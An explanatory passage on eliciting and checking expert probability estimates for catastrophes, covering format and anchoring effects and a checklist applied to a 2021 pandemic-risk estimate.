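In one useful format, experts compare the catastrophe with a familiar chance, such as a run of heads from a fair coin, instead of giving a number. The probability of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, of ten about 1 in 1,000, of fifteen about 1 in 33,000 and of twenty about 1 in a million. Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance when asked for a percentage and 1 in 20,000 when asked for odds, and considers it less likely than ten heads but more likely than fifteen. The last two answers agree, and both contradict the 1%. The organiser should show her all three answers and ask her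 to explain the difference, because averaging them would hide the contradiction.

The examples people are given for comparison can also influence their estimates. In a 1978 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. They told some participants that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as strokes, but those who heard the smaller number generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. An organiser should therefore vary the examples as well as the format.

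The 1978 experiment also suggests a way to choose between formats, since the researchers could compare the answers with real death rates. An organiser could ask experts, in both formats, for small probabilities that she can look up, such as the average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, which is about 1 in 8,500. If their percentages are typically 50 times too high and their odds only twice too high, she has a good reason to prefer odds for the catastrophe as well, though the errors may differ for events without statistics.

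To measure how format affects a group's estimates, the organiser should randomly assign each person to one format, because someone who answers in both can convert 1% to 1 in 100. If the experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, estimates 30 times above or below the typical one are common. Even with that much variation, about 35 people in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, which was enough for such a test.

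An expert can give the same probability however the question is worded and still be wrong. She may, for example, have spent years repeating a "1 in 1,000" that she took from a colleague. Inconsistent answers are more informative because their spread sets a minimum on the uncertainty. If an expert's answers range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20,000 depending on the wording, no one should quote any of them as precise to within a factor of two.

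### A checklist for a pandemic forecast

One example of these checks working together is an estimate from Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics for insurers and governments. In August 2021 the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, published Metabiota's estimate that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 had a 2.5–3.3% chance of happening in any given year. The think tank converted this to a 47–57% chance over 25 years.

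| What to check | Result for the pandemic estimate |
|---|---|
| Is the event clear? | No. Covid-19 had caused about 4.5 million confirmed deaths by then, but the World Health Organization later estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. |
| Do the numbers agree with each other? | Yes. A yearly chance of 2.5% gives 1 − 0.975^25 = 47%, and 3.3% gives 57%. |
| Can the forecaster answer known questions? | A buyer could ask for the model's forecasts of past outbreaks that the company left out when building it. |
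| Do other forecasters agree? | Roughly. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated about 2% a year in the same month, from 400 years of epidemics. |
| Are there earlier signals? | Yes. One is SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002–2003 before health workers contained it. |
| Does the format matter? | Possibly. "1 in 30 to 1 in 40 a year" sounds less alarming than "about 50% in 25 years". |

The agreement with Marani is reassuring but not fully independent confirmation, because both estimates rely on the history of epidemics. If old records miss many outbreaks, both could be wrong in the same direction. SARS could provide separate evidence only if analysts can estimate how likely it was to escape control, which again requires a model.

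The conversion to 25 years is correct only if the yearly chance is constant and known. Suppose the company thought the chance was constant but equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. Those rates give 22% and 72% over 25 years, so the correct figure would be the average of the two, 47%. Converting the average yearly chance of 3% would instead give 53%.

The unclear death toll matters more. Pandemic deaths have a fat tail, and if the tail index is 0.5, a pandemic that kills at least 15 million people is about 55% as likely as one that kills at least 4.5 million. An estimate of 3% a year for the lower threshold would become 1.6% for the higher one. That drop of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the 0.8-point spread between 2.5% and 3.3%, so a buyer should settle which deaths count before paying for the other checks.
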